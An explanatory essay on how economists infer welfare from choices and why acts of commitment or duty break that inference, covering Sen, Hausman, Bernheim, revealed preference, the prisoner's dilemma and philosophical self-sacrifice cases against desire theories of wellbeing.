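# Inferring welfare from choices when people act from commitment

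## How welfare is inferred from choice, and where commitment interferes

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists usually judge whether a policy or product makes people better off by looking at what people choose. If commuters pay extra for a faster train, an analyst concludes that the faster train is better for them by at least the extra fare. Programs that learn what people want from their clicks and ratings rely on much the same inference.

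People do not always choose with their own welfare in view, which makes it harder to infer their welfare from their choices. They keep promises that have become burdensome, admit errors nobody would have noticed, and give money to people they will never meet. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) pointed out that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, with personal welfare only one of them. Sen uses the term "commitment" for acting on a reason other than one's own expected welfare, such as duty or principle. A committed person can be well informed and perfectly rational and still knowingly choose the option that is worse for them.

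To infer welfare from choice, an observer first infers what a person prefers from what they choose, and then infers what is good for them from what they prefer. Economists tend to make both inferences at once, which hides the fact that the two need different justifications.

### From choice to preference

A preference is a person's own comparison between options, of the form "X is better than Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts how economists came to infer preferences from behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the technique of inferring preferences from choices. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. On the simplest rule, X ranks at least as high as Y if the person picks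 X from some menu that also contains Y. X ranks strictly higher if the person also never picks Y from a menu that contains X.

Choices must be consistent to yield a usable ranking. The standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks X when Y is available does not pick Y and reject X from another menu that offers both.

Once the options are ranked, the economist gives each one a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for options higher in the ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee, the numbers could be 2 and 1, or 90 and 3. (Methods based on choices between gambles make the gaps between the numbers meaningful too, but the numbers still describe preferences.) Utility once meant pleasure, and economists used it to explain preference, so that people preferred whatever gave them more utility. Economists now define utility by preference instead,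 but "she maximised her utility" is still easily misread as "she did what was best for herself". Sen complains that under these definitions anyone with consistent choices appears to maximise their own utility, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

Willingness to pay expresses the ranking in money. It is the most a person would give up to have a good. If she has *w* dollars, it is the largest price *p* at which she still chooses the good and *w* − *p* dollars over keeping all *w* dollars and going without the good. The economist Bernheim, who studies how to assess welfare when people choose inconsistently, discusses someone who will accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the decision is framed. He concludes that owning the object improves the person's wellbeing by at least as much as $3 would, and by no more than $5 would. Willingness to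 pay is defined only by what a person chooses, but Bernheim's conclusion is about how well someone's life is going.

### From preference to welfare

Bernheim lists three premises that standard welfare economics uses to infer welfare from choice: each person is the best judge of their own wellbeing; coherent, stable preferences govern those judgements; and preferences guide choices, so that when people choose, they seek to benefit themselves. Suppose a policy leads Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Under these premises, an economist counts her as better off if she would choose the salad over the sandwich. Bernheim and Taubinsky say more bluntly that ordinary policy evaluation assumes people always choose what is best for them.

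Bernheim focuses mostly on the first two premises. He rejects the second because he doubts that people have a settled ranking in mind. He keeps a version of the third, which is hard to object to when someone is choosing a salad, but commitment contradicts that premise.

How far people's preferences can diverge from their welfare depends partly on what welfare is. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) briefly outlines three families of theory that philosophers distinguish. Mental-state theories, the best known of which is hedonism, hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure or happiness. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that it goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether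 or not the person wants or enjoys them. For a hedonist or an objective-list theorist, the claim that people prefer what is good for them is a generalisation about human beings that can be false in particular cases. Only a desire-satisfaction theory could provide a closer link between preference and welfare, and a section below discusses thought experiments that test whether it does.

Analysts can also ask people about their welfare instead of inferring it from their choices. Subjective wellbeing is a person's own report of happiness, satisfaction or feelings. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, divides it into life evaluation (a considered assessment of one's life or some part of it), affect (feelings, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile).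 By 2023, nearly nine in ten OECD countries were asking about life satisfaction in their national household surveys. An analyst who doubts an inference from choice can therefore compare it with these reports, though they also have problems.

### Asha and the $500

Asha has $500 set aside for a holiday. She learns that a stranger needs surgery and cannot afford it, so she pays for the surgery and stays at home. She knows what the holiday would have been like and what the surgery will do, and she decides calmly and without pressure from anyone. She expects that the holiday would have been better for her, even counting any satisfaction from giving. She pays because she thinks she owes it to a person in that position.

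An analyst who sees only the payment might infer that Asha prefers paying for the surgery, because she could have taken the holiday instead. Assuming that what people prefer is better for them, the analyst would conclude that paying was better for her, and worth at least the $500 she gave up.

Inferring Asha's preference from her choice works reasonably well. Once she had considered everything that matters to her, she did rank paying above the holiday. (Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman disagree about whether "preference" should mean an overall ranking of this kind, as the next section discusses.) The reasoning fails at "what people prefer is better for them". Asha ranked the options by what she owed, but the analyst has read the result as a ranking by what would do her good. The $500 measures how much she was prepared to give up to do what she thought right. As a measure of her benefit,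 it probably has the wrong sign, because by her own estimate she ended up worse off.

Asha's choice to pay shows that paying gave her more utility only in the index sense, in which paying is assigned a higher number because she chose it. We cannot infer from this that paying made her life go better. A philosopher might argue that acting rightly is one of the objective goods, so that Asha is better off for having paid, whatever she thinks about it. That may be true, but the argument would have to rest on a view about the value of acting rightly, which cannot be inferred from her payment.

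Checking her choices for consistency will not expose the problem either. Asha could face the same decision every year, pay whenever the price was $500 or less, refuse whenever it was more, and satisfy the weak axiom. Principles do sometimes produce apparent inconsistency, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple but would have taken it had there been an orange as well. Her choice between the apple and nothing reverses when the orange is added, so an observer would notice that something besides a taste for fruit is influencing her.

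The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that people's preferences take in other people, social justice, traditions and moral ideas, all of which influence what they choose, while a person's view of their own welfare is supposed to be about themselves. It therefore does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. If Asha's preferences include her duties, they predict that she will make the payment but don't show whether it makes her better off. If they cover only her own good, she prefers the holiday, and her preference no longer predicts what she does.

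### Sympathy and commitment

The inference can still hold when people care about others. Suppose the thought of the stranger's illness had been keeping Asha awake, and she paid so that she could stop worrying. Her own welfare would then have depended on the stranger's, and the analyst would be roughly right that paying was good for her. Sen calls this sympathy, meaning concern for others that works through one's own welfare. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* reproduces his example of torture. If knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. You are acting from commitment if the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Commitment interests Sen mainly because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", which much of traditional economic theory treats as identical.

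Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, observe that rational choice theory can account for sympathy fairly easily, since a sympathetic person's welfare depends on more than the goods that person enjoys. Commitment is harder to account for because the motive is unconnected to the agent's welfare, however broadly one defines welfare.

Sen gives two definitions of commitment, and the difference between them affects what an observer may conclude. Peacock (2019) sets out both in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. On the narrow definition, a person acts from commitment when they choose an act they believe will bring them less welfare than another act open to them, as Asha does. The wider definition also includes acts that happen to be best for the chooser, provided that is not why they chose them. The test is whether the person would have done the same if they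 had expected to do less well by it. Suppose Asha had come to dread the resort she had booked for her holiday, so that paying for the surgery was better for her too. If she would have paid even if the holiday had been better for her, she still acted from commitment on the wider definition.

Peacock concludes that people who act from commitment may expect their choice to leave them as well off as possible, as badly off as possible, or anything in between. Learning that someone acted from commitment, such as a sense of duty, therefore removes a reason to think the choice was good for them, but on the wider definition it gives no reason to think it was bad for them.

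Motives can also be mixed. Asha might feel for the stranger, be glad when the operation succeeds, and still have paid because she owed it. Sen notes that a person can feel sympathy without acting from it; a helpful act is based on sympathy only if it depends on the comfort the helper gets. An observer would see the same payment whatever the motive. Sen therefore thought that economists could not learn how common commitment is from actual choices alone, and would need other sources, including introspection and discussion.

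### Mistaken choices are a different problem

Economists have long known that people sometimes choose what is worse for them by mistake, and they have good tools for those cases.

One kind is ignorance. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma must choose between two closed boxes. The red one holds apples and the yellow one pears, but she misremembers the yellow one as holding bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with the fruit she likes least. Bernheim distinguishes her direct judgement, about the fruit she cares about, from her indirect judgement, about boxes that are only a means to it, and only the indirect judgement is mistaken.

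*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives a costlier example. Some workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock, and surveys find that workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Such portfolios reflect confusion about risk at least as much as a preference for it.

Weak will is the other kind, and Beshears and colleagues work through a small model of it. An investment costs 4 units of utility now and returns 6 one period later. The person gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. Planning well in advance, with both cost and benefit in the future, the person computes

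−½(4) + ½(6) = +1

and intends to invest. When the day comes the cost is immediate, the sum becomes

−4 + ½(6) = −1

and the person puts it off. An observer now has two revealed preferences that contradict each other. Procrastination of this sort may be part of the reason why defaults have such large effects on saving. At four companies that changed their pension rules, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled six months after hire when they had to sign up, against 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

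In these cases the inference first fails at the step from choice to preference. Norma's pick of the yellow box does not show that she prefers pears to apples, and the procrastinator's delay does not settle which of two rankings is the real one. The remedy is to find the choice the person would make without the error, for example by letting Norma look in the boxes or letting the procrastinator sign up in advance. Such corrections aim to identify what Beshears and colleagues call "normative preferences", the ones that represent a person's actual interests. Beshears and colleagues also list circumstances that should make an economist suspicious of a choice: passivity, complexity, lack of experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times.

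None of that describes Asha, who would still pay if she knew every fact about the holiday and the surgery and had a month to think. Sen's narrow definition of commitment requires that the person *believe* the act will bring her less welfare, so it excludes acts that go against self-interest only because someone failed to foresee the consequences. Beshears and colleagues also write of a "wedge", but theirs is between what people choose and what they would choose without error, whereas Sen's remains even when people make no errors. A procedure that discards mistaken choices and treats the rest as evidence of welfare will therefore keep Asha's choice to pay $500 and count it as a gain to her. Bernheim's procedure works roughly this way, and he says he is answering challenges from behavioural economics and leaving the philosophers' objections aside.

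### Why economists still start from choice

With a hole like this in it, the inference might seem hard to defend. It survives because the alternatives have holes as well.

Choices are observable and often already recorded, but this is a weaker advantage than economists used to think, since, as Bernheim concedes, survey answers are just as observable as purchases. The stronger advantage is that people have to give something up to fake a choice. Asha gave up $500, whereas saying that one would pay for a stranger's surgery costs nothing and sounds good. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, though low ratings were common for past happiness. Bernheim and Andreoni also asked one group how happy they would feel after a bad event, and another group how happy they would *say* they were if asked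 after the same event. The second group's ratings were significantly higher. These preliminary findings suggest that people knowingly overstate their happiness when asked about it.

People can also change how they use a survey scale. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim suspects that they have reset what the middle of the scale means. If he is right, their willingness to pay is the better guide to how the condition affects them, as one would expect when a choice is private and self-regarding.

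Another reason to defer to choice is respect for people's own judgement. Each person has access to their own experience that nobody else has, and it is their life. An analyst who defers to choice does not have to decide whether pleasure matters more than achievement, because each chooser has already weighed such things. Bernheim adds that choosing for oneself and advising a policy maker both aim to pick the option that promotes the person's wellbeing, while answering a survey question does not. In his example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but she takes soda and explains that she is better off with it because she has to drive home. Bernheim concludes that "happy" is too narrow a word and that her choice captures her welfare better. That may be right, but suppose she is worried about the risk to other people on the road, and would take the soda even if she were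 certain to get home unhurt herself. Then her answer about the wine accurately reported her own good, and her choice of soda was an act of commitment, like Asha's $500.

Respect for Asha's judgement supports the same conclusion. She judged that she ought to pay, but also that the holiday would have been better for her. An analyst who credits her with a $500 benefit uses the first judgement to overrule the second.

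## Is preference one total ranking or several? Sen and Hausman

Whether Asha "preferred" to pay for the stranger's surgery depends on whether a person's preferences include their duties. Sen and Hausman agree that economists have been careless about this, and that her payment does not show she gained by making it. But Sen wants economists to distinguish several notions of preference, while Hausman wants a single notion that includes everything that moves a person to choose, and would use other words for welfare and duty.

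### One ordering with four jobs

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, attacked the idea that economists can learn what people prefer only by watching what they choose. Summing up the objection four years later in *Rational Fools*, Sen wrote that this approach presumes too little, because there are other ways to find out what people prefer and how they are faring, and too much, because choices may be compromises of the kind Asha made.

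In *Rational Fools*, Sen objects to the single preference ordering that economic theory credits to each person. Economists use it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He says that someone with no use for these distinctions could still choose consistently but would be "a bit of a fool", which gives the paper its title.

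We need at least two orderings to describe Asha, since the holiday ranks first for her own welfare and the surgery ranks first in her view of what should be done. If she had been tired and short of willpower that week, she might have gone on the holiday. Her choice would then have matched her welfare, but her moral view would not have changed.

Sen blames the confusion partly on definitions that make anyone who chooses consistently appear to maximise their own utility. He calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against it in his Rolls Chapel sermons in the 1720s. People outside economics also try to learn about attitudes only from choices. For example, Sen's qualifying examination in English literature at Calcutta University included a question in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which of them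 they would choose.

A theory that explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour looks circular. Sen concedes that it has some content, because people could in principle refute it by choosing inconsistently. In practice, inconsistency is hard to detect. People like variety, so someone who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday has not contradicted herself. If the observer waits longer between choices, her tastes may have changed.

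### Hausman's single ranking

In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Hausman is "very much in Sen's camp" in rejecting revealed preference theory. He also agrees that preference is complex, often incomplete and dependent on context. But he thinks one conception of preference, and a separate analysis of the many factors that shape it, would serve Sen's concerns better. He developed the proposal in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*.

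Sen's *Rational Fools* identifies two central meanings of "preference": a ranking by expected advantage, and a ranking that represents a person's choices. Hausman rejects both, and *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's book, sets out his reasons. Hausman finds expected advantage too narrow because very few people treat "What do I prefer?" and "What is best for me?" as the same question. Moral and aesthetic considerations, passions and whims also influence what people prefer.

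Preference can't be defined as choice, because choice also depends on what people believe. Hausman's example is Romeo, who finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead, and takes poison. She is alive, so his options are dying and eloping with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is false.

The economist Decancq is not sure how much this matters to colleagues who mostly study situations where beliefs stay fixed. A defender of revealed preference could also describe the options as Romeo saw them, so that he chose death over life without Juliet. That gives the right answer, but only to an observer who already knows what Romeo believed, which no one could learn just from seeing him take the poison.

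Hausman bases his own definition on what economists need preferences to do. In the book's fourth chapter, *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, he argues that preferences must form a ranking that is complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The ranking, together with the person's beliefs and the constraints on what they can do, must determine what they choose. It must therefore be a total ranking that incorporates every factor the person takes to influence their choice, so that "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices".

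### Two descriptions of Jill

Jill has promised her husband that she will stay sober, and she drinks water with dinner. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo quotes two descriptions that Hausman uses to introduce his terms. In the first, Jill preferred wine but drank water because of her promise. In the second, she drank water because she preferred to, though without the promise she would have preferred wine.

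In ordinary English, we can truthfully say of the same evening both that Jill preferred wine and that she preferred water. When we say she preferred wine, we treat her promise as a separate consideration that outweighed her preference. Hausman calls this an "overall" preference, one that covers most of what matters to her. When we say she preferred water, we have already counted the promise, so the preference is "total".

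An overall preference is not the same as an expected-advantage ranking. Jill might have wanted wine partly because her guest had brought the bottle and would be pleased to see her drink it. In that case, even with her promise set aside, her preference would reflect her guest's pleasure as well as her own good. An economist who wants to know whether the water was better for Jill has to ask that question separately, whichever description he uses.

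### Four reasons for the total ranking

Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, lists four reasons Hausman gives for reserving "preference" for the total ranking. The first is that economists already use the word this way. Keeping only the meaning they rely on to predict choices would also reduce confusion, because the word would then have just one of Sen's four meanings and the other three would need their own names.

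Hausman's second reason is that his usage separates what preferences are from what they depend on. If "preference" meant expected advantage, the definition would settle what people base their preferences on. With a total ranking, economists can still investigate whether Jill's preference for water comes from thirst, her health or her promise. According to Decancq, Hausman thinks they should do so by distinguishing "final" preferences, which are among the alternatives themselves, from "distal" preferences, which concern the alternatives' properties and consequences. Multi-attribute utility theory is one way to get from distal preferences to final ones, by assigning values to the attributes of each alternative and combining them.

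In a simple version of that theory, Asha might score the holiday at 10 for her own welfare and 0 for doing what she owes, and the surgery at 4 and 9. Adding the scores gives

holiday: 10 + 0 = 10

surgery: 4 + 9 = 13

so she pays. Her total ranking puts the surgery first, and the 10 and the 4 still show that the holiday would have been better for her. Hausman's usage therefore keeps the distinction Sen cares about, but moves it from the preference to the considerations behind it. An observer who sees only Asha's payment learns that the surgery's total is higher and nothing about the separate scores. Decancq also worries that the explanation has only moved back a step, since somebody still has to say where the distal preferences come from.

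Hausman's third reason is everyday usage, which I think is the weakest of the four. He claims only that it fits roughly, and his own example shows why, since people say that Jill preferred wine at least as readily as they say that she preferred water. Lehtinen regards these first three reasons as pragmatic and thinks they carry much less weight than Hausman's fourth, which is that game theory and expected utility theory can predict and explain choices only if preferences are total.

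### Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the money each would receive and a total ranking Ana might have if she thinks it wrong to exploit someone who cooperates.

| Outcome | Ana's money | Ben's money | Ana's total ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $3 | $3 | 1st |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | $5 | $0 | 2nd |
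| Both defect | $1 | $1 | 3rd |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | $0 | $5 | 4th |

If Ana and Ben care only about their own money, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets $5 by defecting instead of $3. If he defects, she gets $1 by defecting instead of $0. The same is true for Ben. Both therefore defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

Many people cooperate in situations like this. Sen would say that someone can see where her advantage lies and cooperate anyway, out of commitment. Hausman replies that the dollars describe only the material results, and that defining a game also requires the players' preferences. If Ana has the total ranking in the table, she wants to cooperate if Ben cooperates and defect if he defects. If Ben's ranking mirrors hers, mutual cooperation is stable, because neither would want to switch. Mutual defection is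 stable too, so what they do depends on what each expects the other to do. With these preferences, they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. Hausman agrees with the game theorist Ken Binmore that people who cooperate in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma are either irrational or playing some other game.

Under Sen's usage, economists could not work out from the payoffs what Ana will do, and Hausman thinks this drawback is too serious. Lehtinen quotes him as asking, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?"

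Lehtinen suggests an answer that Sen could give. To predict choices, game theorists always need a solution concept as well as preferences and beliefs. A solution concept is a rule for working out what players with given preferences will do, such as the rule that no player should be able to do better by changing only their own strategy. Sen could say that commitment changes this rule and leaves Ana's payoffs as they are, and that the new rule leads her to cooperate. Lehtinen admits that such a rule would be hard to formalise and that it would be hard to say when it applies. He himself agrees with Hausman that payoffs should include everything that could motivate a player, because otherwise the description of the game is incomplete.

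Hausman's argument is a good one for game theorists, but it gives them less predictive power than it first appears to. If they wait for Ana to cooperate and then write down a ranking that puts cooperation first, they have predicted nothing. Hausman recognises this and says economists must also study how players form their preferences.

Total rankings also change what an economist can say about the players' welfare. When the players care only about money, it is natural to say that mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Once the payoffs include duties, a player may rank one outcome below another simply because it seems less honourable, so both players could be more comfortable in an outcome they both rank lower.

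### Rules that are not goals

Hausman can accommodate everything Sen has described so far by adding another consideration to the ranking. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, from the same 2005 symposium as Hausman's essay, Sen (2005) credits Gary Becker and others with broadening what economists count as self-interest, but argues that a person can have good reason to pursue something other than self-interest, however broadly economists define it. Hausman does not dispute this. Sen's stronger claim is that people can also follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. He argues that living in a society gives people reasons to take account of others' goals without adopting those goals as their own.

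In an example from Sen that Lehtinen recounts, Sen has the window seat on an aeroplane and lowers the shade so that a fellow passenger can play a silly computer game. He does this out of courtesy, not for his own benefit, and he need not care whether the game goes well. Sen thinks such a choice can be counterpreferential, meaning it goes against the chooser's preferences.

On Hausman's definition, no choice can be counterpreferential in this sense. He considers whether courtesy might be a constraint on Sen instead of a preference, and gives two replies. First, constraints are facts about what a person can choose, and Sen could have left the shade up. Second, if we nevertheless treat courtesy as having removed that option, then Sen did not reject an available option he preferred, and an observer who thinks he acted against his preferences has listed the options wrongly. Either way, Sen most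 preferred to lower the shade.

Lehtinen finds this argument unpersuasive. He says it is not very plausible that Sen preferred to lower the shade, and that the argument works only for someone who already accepts that preferences are total. Sen was also not mistaken about his own options, whatever an observer might have thought. Sen and Hausman agree about the considerations that led Sen to lower the shade and disagree only about which concept describes the case, so Lehtinen thinks the plausibility of the description matters.

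A total ranking can usually reproduce a rule-follower's choices, but the options then need more detailed descriptions. The cabin is equally dark whether Sen lowers the shade at a passenger's request or a flight attendant lowers it, but only the first is a courtesy on Sen's part. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, allows that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He thinks a theory that treats people as maximisers can accommodate this, but only if economists significantly modify the regularities they usually expect in people's choices. Erna's refusal of the last apple looks inconsistent until "taking the last apple" counts as a different option from "taking an apple". As economists distinguish options more finely, fewer choices could contradict the theory.

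Sen's 1997 paper also raises a difficulty that finer descriptions do not solve, which is that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have to answer the employer by Friday. Her answer need not show that she ranked the option she chose higher, whether by her own good or by any other standard.

Counting Sen's rules as part of a total ranking mostly relabels them and does little to explain how people deliberate. Two passengers might both lower the shade for different reasons. One weighs courtesy against the view, and would have kept the shade up to see the Alps. The other thinks the request settles the matter and never considers the view. On a cloudy day they behave alike, and Hausman would say that both preferred to lower the shade. An economist could try to estimate how much the first passenger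 values the view, but the second made no trade-off between courtesy and the view to measure.

Economists can include duties in preferences, as Hausman recommends, without harming their inferences about welfare, as long as they also accept his view that satisfying a preference need not benefit the person who has it. An economist who includes duties but still measures welfare by preference satisfaction will record every act of duty as a personal gain. Sen's habit of asking which ranking is meant guards against that mistake, though it makes the theory less tidy.

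Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's claims that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations and that economists are right to conceive of them that way. Angner thinks economists do not need the kind of explicit definition of preference Hausman is looking for, though Hausman has provided a useful model of the theory. If Angner is right, economists can keep using preferences to predict choices without settling what preferences are. They would still need a separate reason to think that people are better off with what they prefer.

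### Behavioural and genuine preference

Fanciullo thinks Hausman noticed a real ambiguity in the case of Jill but did not explain it. Saying that an overall preference covers "most of what matters" does not specify which considerations it leaves out. Fanciullo looks for the answer in the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between two senses of "desire". People genuinely desire something when it attracts or excites them. They desire it in a merely behavioural sense when they are only disposed to pursue it, as with a visit to a dentist they dread.

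Fanciullo argues that preferences are comparisons built on desires. Someone can want a glass of water without comparing it to anything, but cannot prefer the water unless there is some alternative. A person's behavioural preference is based on all their relevant desires and aversions, and their genuine preference only on the genuine ones. Jill genuinely prefers wine but behaviourally prefers water because of her promise. He adds that readers can accept the distinction even if they reject his account of how preferences depend on desires.

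Each sense of preference is then closely tied to either choice or welfare, but not to both. People always choose what they most prefer behaviourally, because Fanciullo defines the term that way. Such a preference may have little to do with their welfare. Someone who prefers ten minutes of torture to twenty does not benefit from the ten minutes. Genuine preference is closer to welfare, since people seem to do better when they get what attracts them more, but they often choose against it. Fanciullo argues that revealed preference theory seems plausible because economists switch between the two senses. They mean behavioural preference when they say that people choose what they prefer, and genuine preference when they say that people are better off with what they prefer.

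Fanciullo raises the same objection to economists who try to correct for mistakes, since a perfectly rational person might still prefer to suffer harm in someone else's place.

Fanciullo's distinction is helpful, but I would not lean on it as heavily as he does.

He takes trips to the dentist and early meetings as evidence that people choose against their genuine preferences so often that their choices don't even count as evidence of those preferences. But people go to the dentist because they are averse to toothache, and that aversion is as genuine as any other. If genuine preference includes all such aversions, many of these people are doing what they genuinely prefer. Jill's water and Asha's payment are better examples, because neither was chosen for any benefit to the chooser.

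Genuine preference can also diverge from welfare. Suppose the stranger's recovery really does attract Asha more than the holiday does. Fanciullo considers a similar case, in which someone genuinely prefers to take on a harm to save another person. He replies that it is in itself at least somewhat good for people when a genuine preference appears to them to be satisfied. If the pain outweighs that experience, they are still worse off overall. This seems sensible, but it means that someone can knowingly end up worse off even when acting on a genuine preference.

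It is also unclear how an economist would find out what people genuinely prefer. Fanciullo rules out choices as evidence, and thinks that asking people is of limited use because they are often wrong about their own feelings. He tentatively suggests that economists look instead at people's opportunities to satisfy their genuine preferences, through access to things like health, work and social groups.

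Lehtinen doubts that Sen and Hausman disagree as much as they seem to, except about counterpreferential choice, where their disagreement is real. They agree about welfare. Whether "preference" is used as Sen, Hausman or Fanciullo uses it, Jill's choice of water does not by itself show that water was better for her. An observer would also have to know something about why she chose it.

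## Thought experiments about self-sacrifice and desire theories of wellbeing

A desire-satisfaction theorist can answer the puzzle about Asha by saying that paying for the surgery was better for her than the holiday, and that she was wrong to expect otherwise. On this theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, and most of its defenders, as Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, add that satisfying a stronger desire does more good. Once Asha had considered everything, she wanted to pay for the surgery more than she wanted the holiday. If this answer were right, economists would not need to justify their step from preference to welfare, because a person's informed preferences would settle what was good for them.

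Philosophers have tested the theory on imagined cases. They describe someone's situation in full, judge whether that person ends up better or worse off, and check whether the theory implies the same conclusion.

### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, imagined a father who wants more than anything else for his four sons to attend an expensive private college. His only large asset is a life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons all finish college and lead happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that the father knew what his life would have been like if he had chosen to live. He would have failed to pay for college and sometimes felt guilty about it, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life.

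It seems obvious that the father gave up some of his own good for his sons. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, sets out Overvold's three conditions for genuine self-sacrifice. The agent must foresee a loss of welfare, act voluntarily, and have an alternative that they correctly predict would be better for them. The father meets all three. Overvold conceded that these conditions include trivial losses, which we would not normally call self-sacrifice, but he did not need stricter ones for his argument, which runs as follows.

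1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the agent does it voluntarily, foresees that it will cost them welfare, and correctly believes that another available act would be better for them.
2. When people act voluntarily, they do what they most want to do, all things considered.
3. What an informed person most wants to do, all things considered, is what is best for that person.
4. So when people act voluntarily and know what they are giving up, they do what is best for them (from 2 and 3).
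5. So no act is ever a self-sacrifice (from 1 and 4).

The father's act is clearly one of self-sacrifice, so at least one of the first three premises must be false. Overvold rejected premise 3, the desire theory of wellbeing.

Premise 2 looks open to the objection that people sometimes act from duty and not from desire. Overvold replied that he was using "want" to cover any motive, so that a man who does his duty wanted to do it. That makes premise 2 nearly true by definition, but it also makes premise 3 much harder to believe. People plausibly benefit from getting what they want when wanting means something like longing or hoping. If wanting covers every motive, including a grim sense of obligation, there is no obvious reason to expect people to benefit from getting what they want.

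Premise 3 is meant to hold for every informed person who could exist, so one convincing exception is enough to refute it, even an invented one like the father's case. But because the case is invented, we can't infer from it how often real people knowingly choose what is worse for them, or how much worse it is.

Richard Brandt had defended the kind of theory Overvold attacked, but he accepted the argument in 1982. He agreed that if self-interest is to differ from self-sacrifice, a person must have some desires that it would not be in his own interest to satisfy. Heathwood lists many others who made the same complaint, including Sen, with his charge of "definitional egoism". In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt (1991) gave up the desire theory altogether. One reason was that we do not think an event worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Another was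 that the theory has no sensible account of what is good for people whose desires change.

### Rosati on losing part of oneself

In 2009 the philosopher Connie Rosati denied premise 1, arguing that a self-sacrifice need not involve any loss of welfare, because what the agent gives up is part of the self. Mariqueo-Russell's doctoral thesis, *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), discusses her proposal. For Rosati, the self includes a person's physical, emotional and psychological integrity, along with some of their projects and relationships. The father gives up all of it. Sheila, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, does too, in a different way. She has a disease that will destroy her memory unless she buys a fairly cheap medicine, but she prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a war-ravaged city.

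Rosati's account can explain why lost lives and limbs are the first examples of self-sacrifice that come to mind, but it handles other cases less well. Mariqueo-Russell points out that someone could give all their savings to charity and keep their body, mind and central projects intact, and we would still call it a sacrifice. Conversely, suppose you donate a kidney to a stranger, who turns out to be a billionaire and gives you a large share of their fortune. You have lost part of your body, so on Rosati's account you have sacrificed yourself, even though you are far better off.

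Even if she is right about the word "sacrifice", a desire theorist who accepts premises 2 and 3 must still say that the father and Sheila each did what was best for themselves. People find that conclusion incredible, and it is the one that matters for Asha, because an analyst wants to know whether her welfare fell, whatever we call her act.

### Counting only some desires

Overvold considered going back to hedonism, under which a sacrifice is a voluntary loss of one's own pleasure, but he thought that knowledge, power and achievement also add to a person's welfare. He preferred to repair the desire theory by ignoring some desires. On his account, a desire counts towards a person's self-interest only if what the person wants could not logically be the case at a given time unless they existed at that time. The father's sons can attend college whether or not he is alive, so his desire that they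 do so is ignored. His desires to go on living and enjoy himself still count, and by that standard he should not have killed himself.

Derek Parfit discussed a similar restriction using a different case. Suppose you talk to an ill stranger on a train and come to want very much for them to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger is cured without your ever hearing about it. On an unrestricted desire theory, the cure made your life go better. Hardly anyone believes this, and Parfit's "Success Theory" avoids this conclusion by counting only desires about one's own life.

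Both restrictions leave out things that seem to matter to people's welfare. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives the example of a fan who deeply wants their team to win. The desire is about the team, not the fan, but surely something good has happened to the fan when the team wins. A hedonist would count the fan's pleasure in the victory, and it would be strange for a desire theorist to be stricter.

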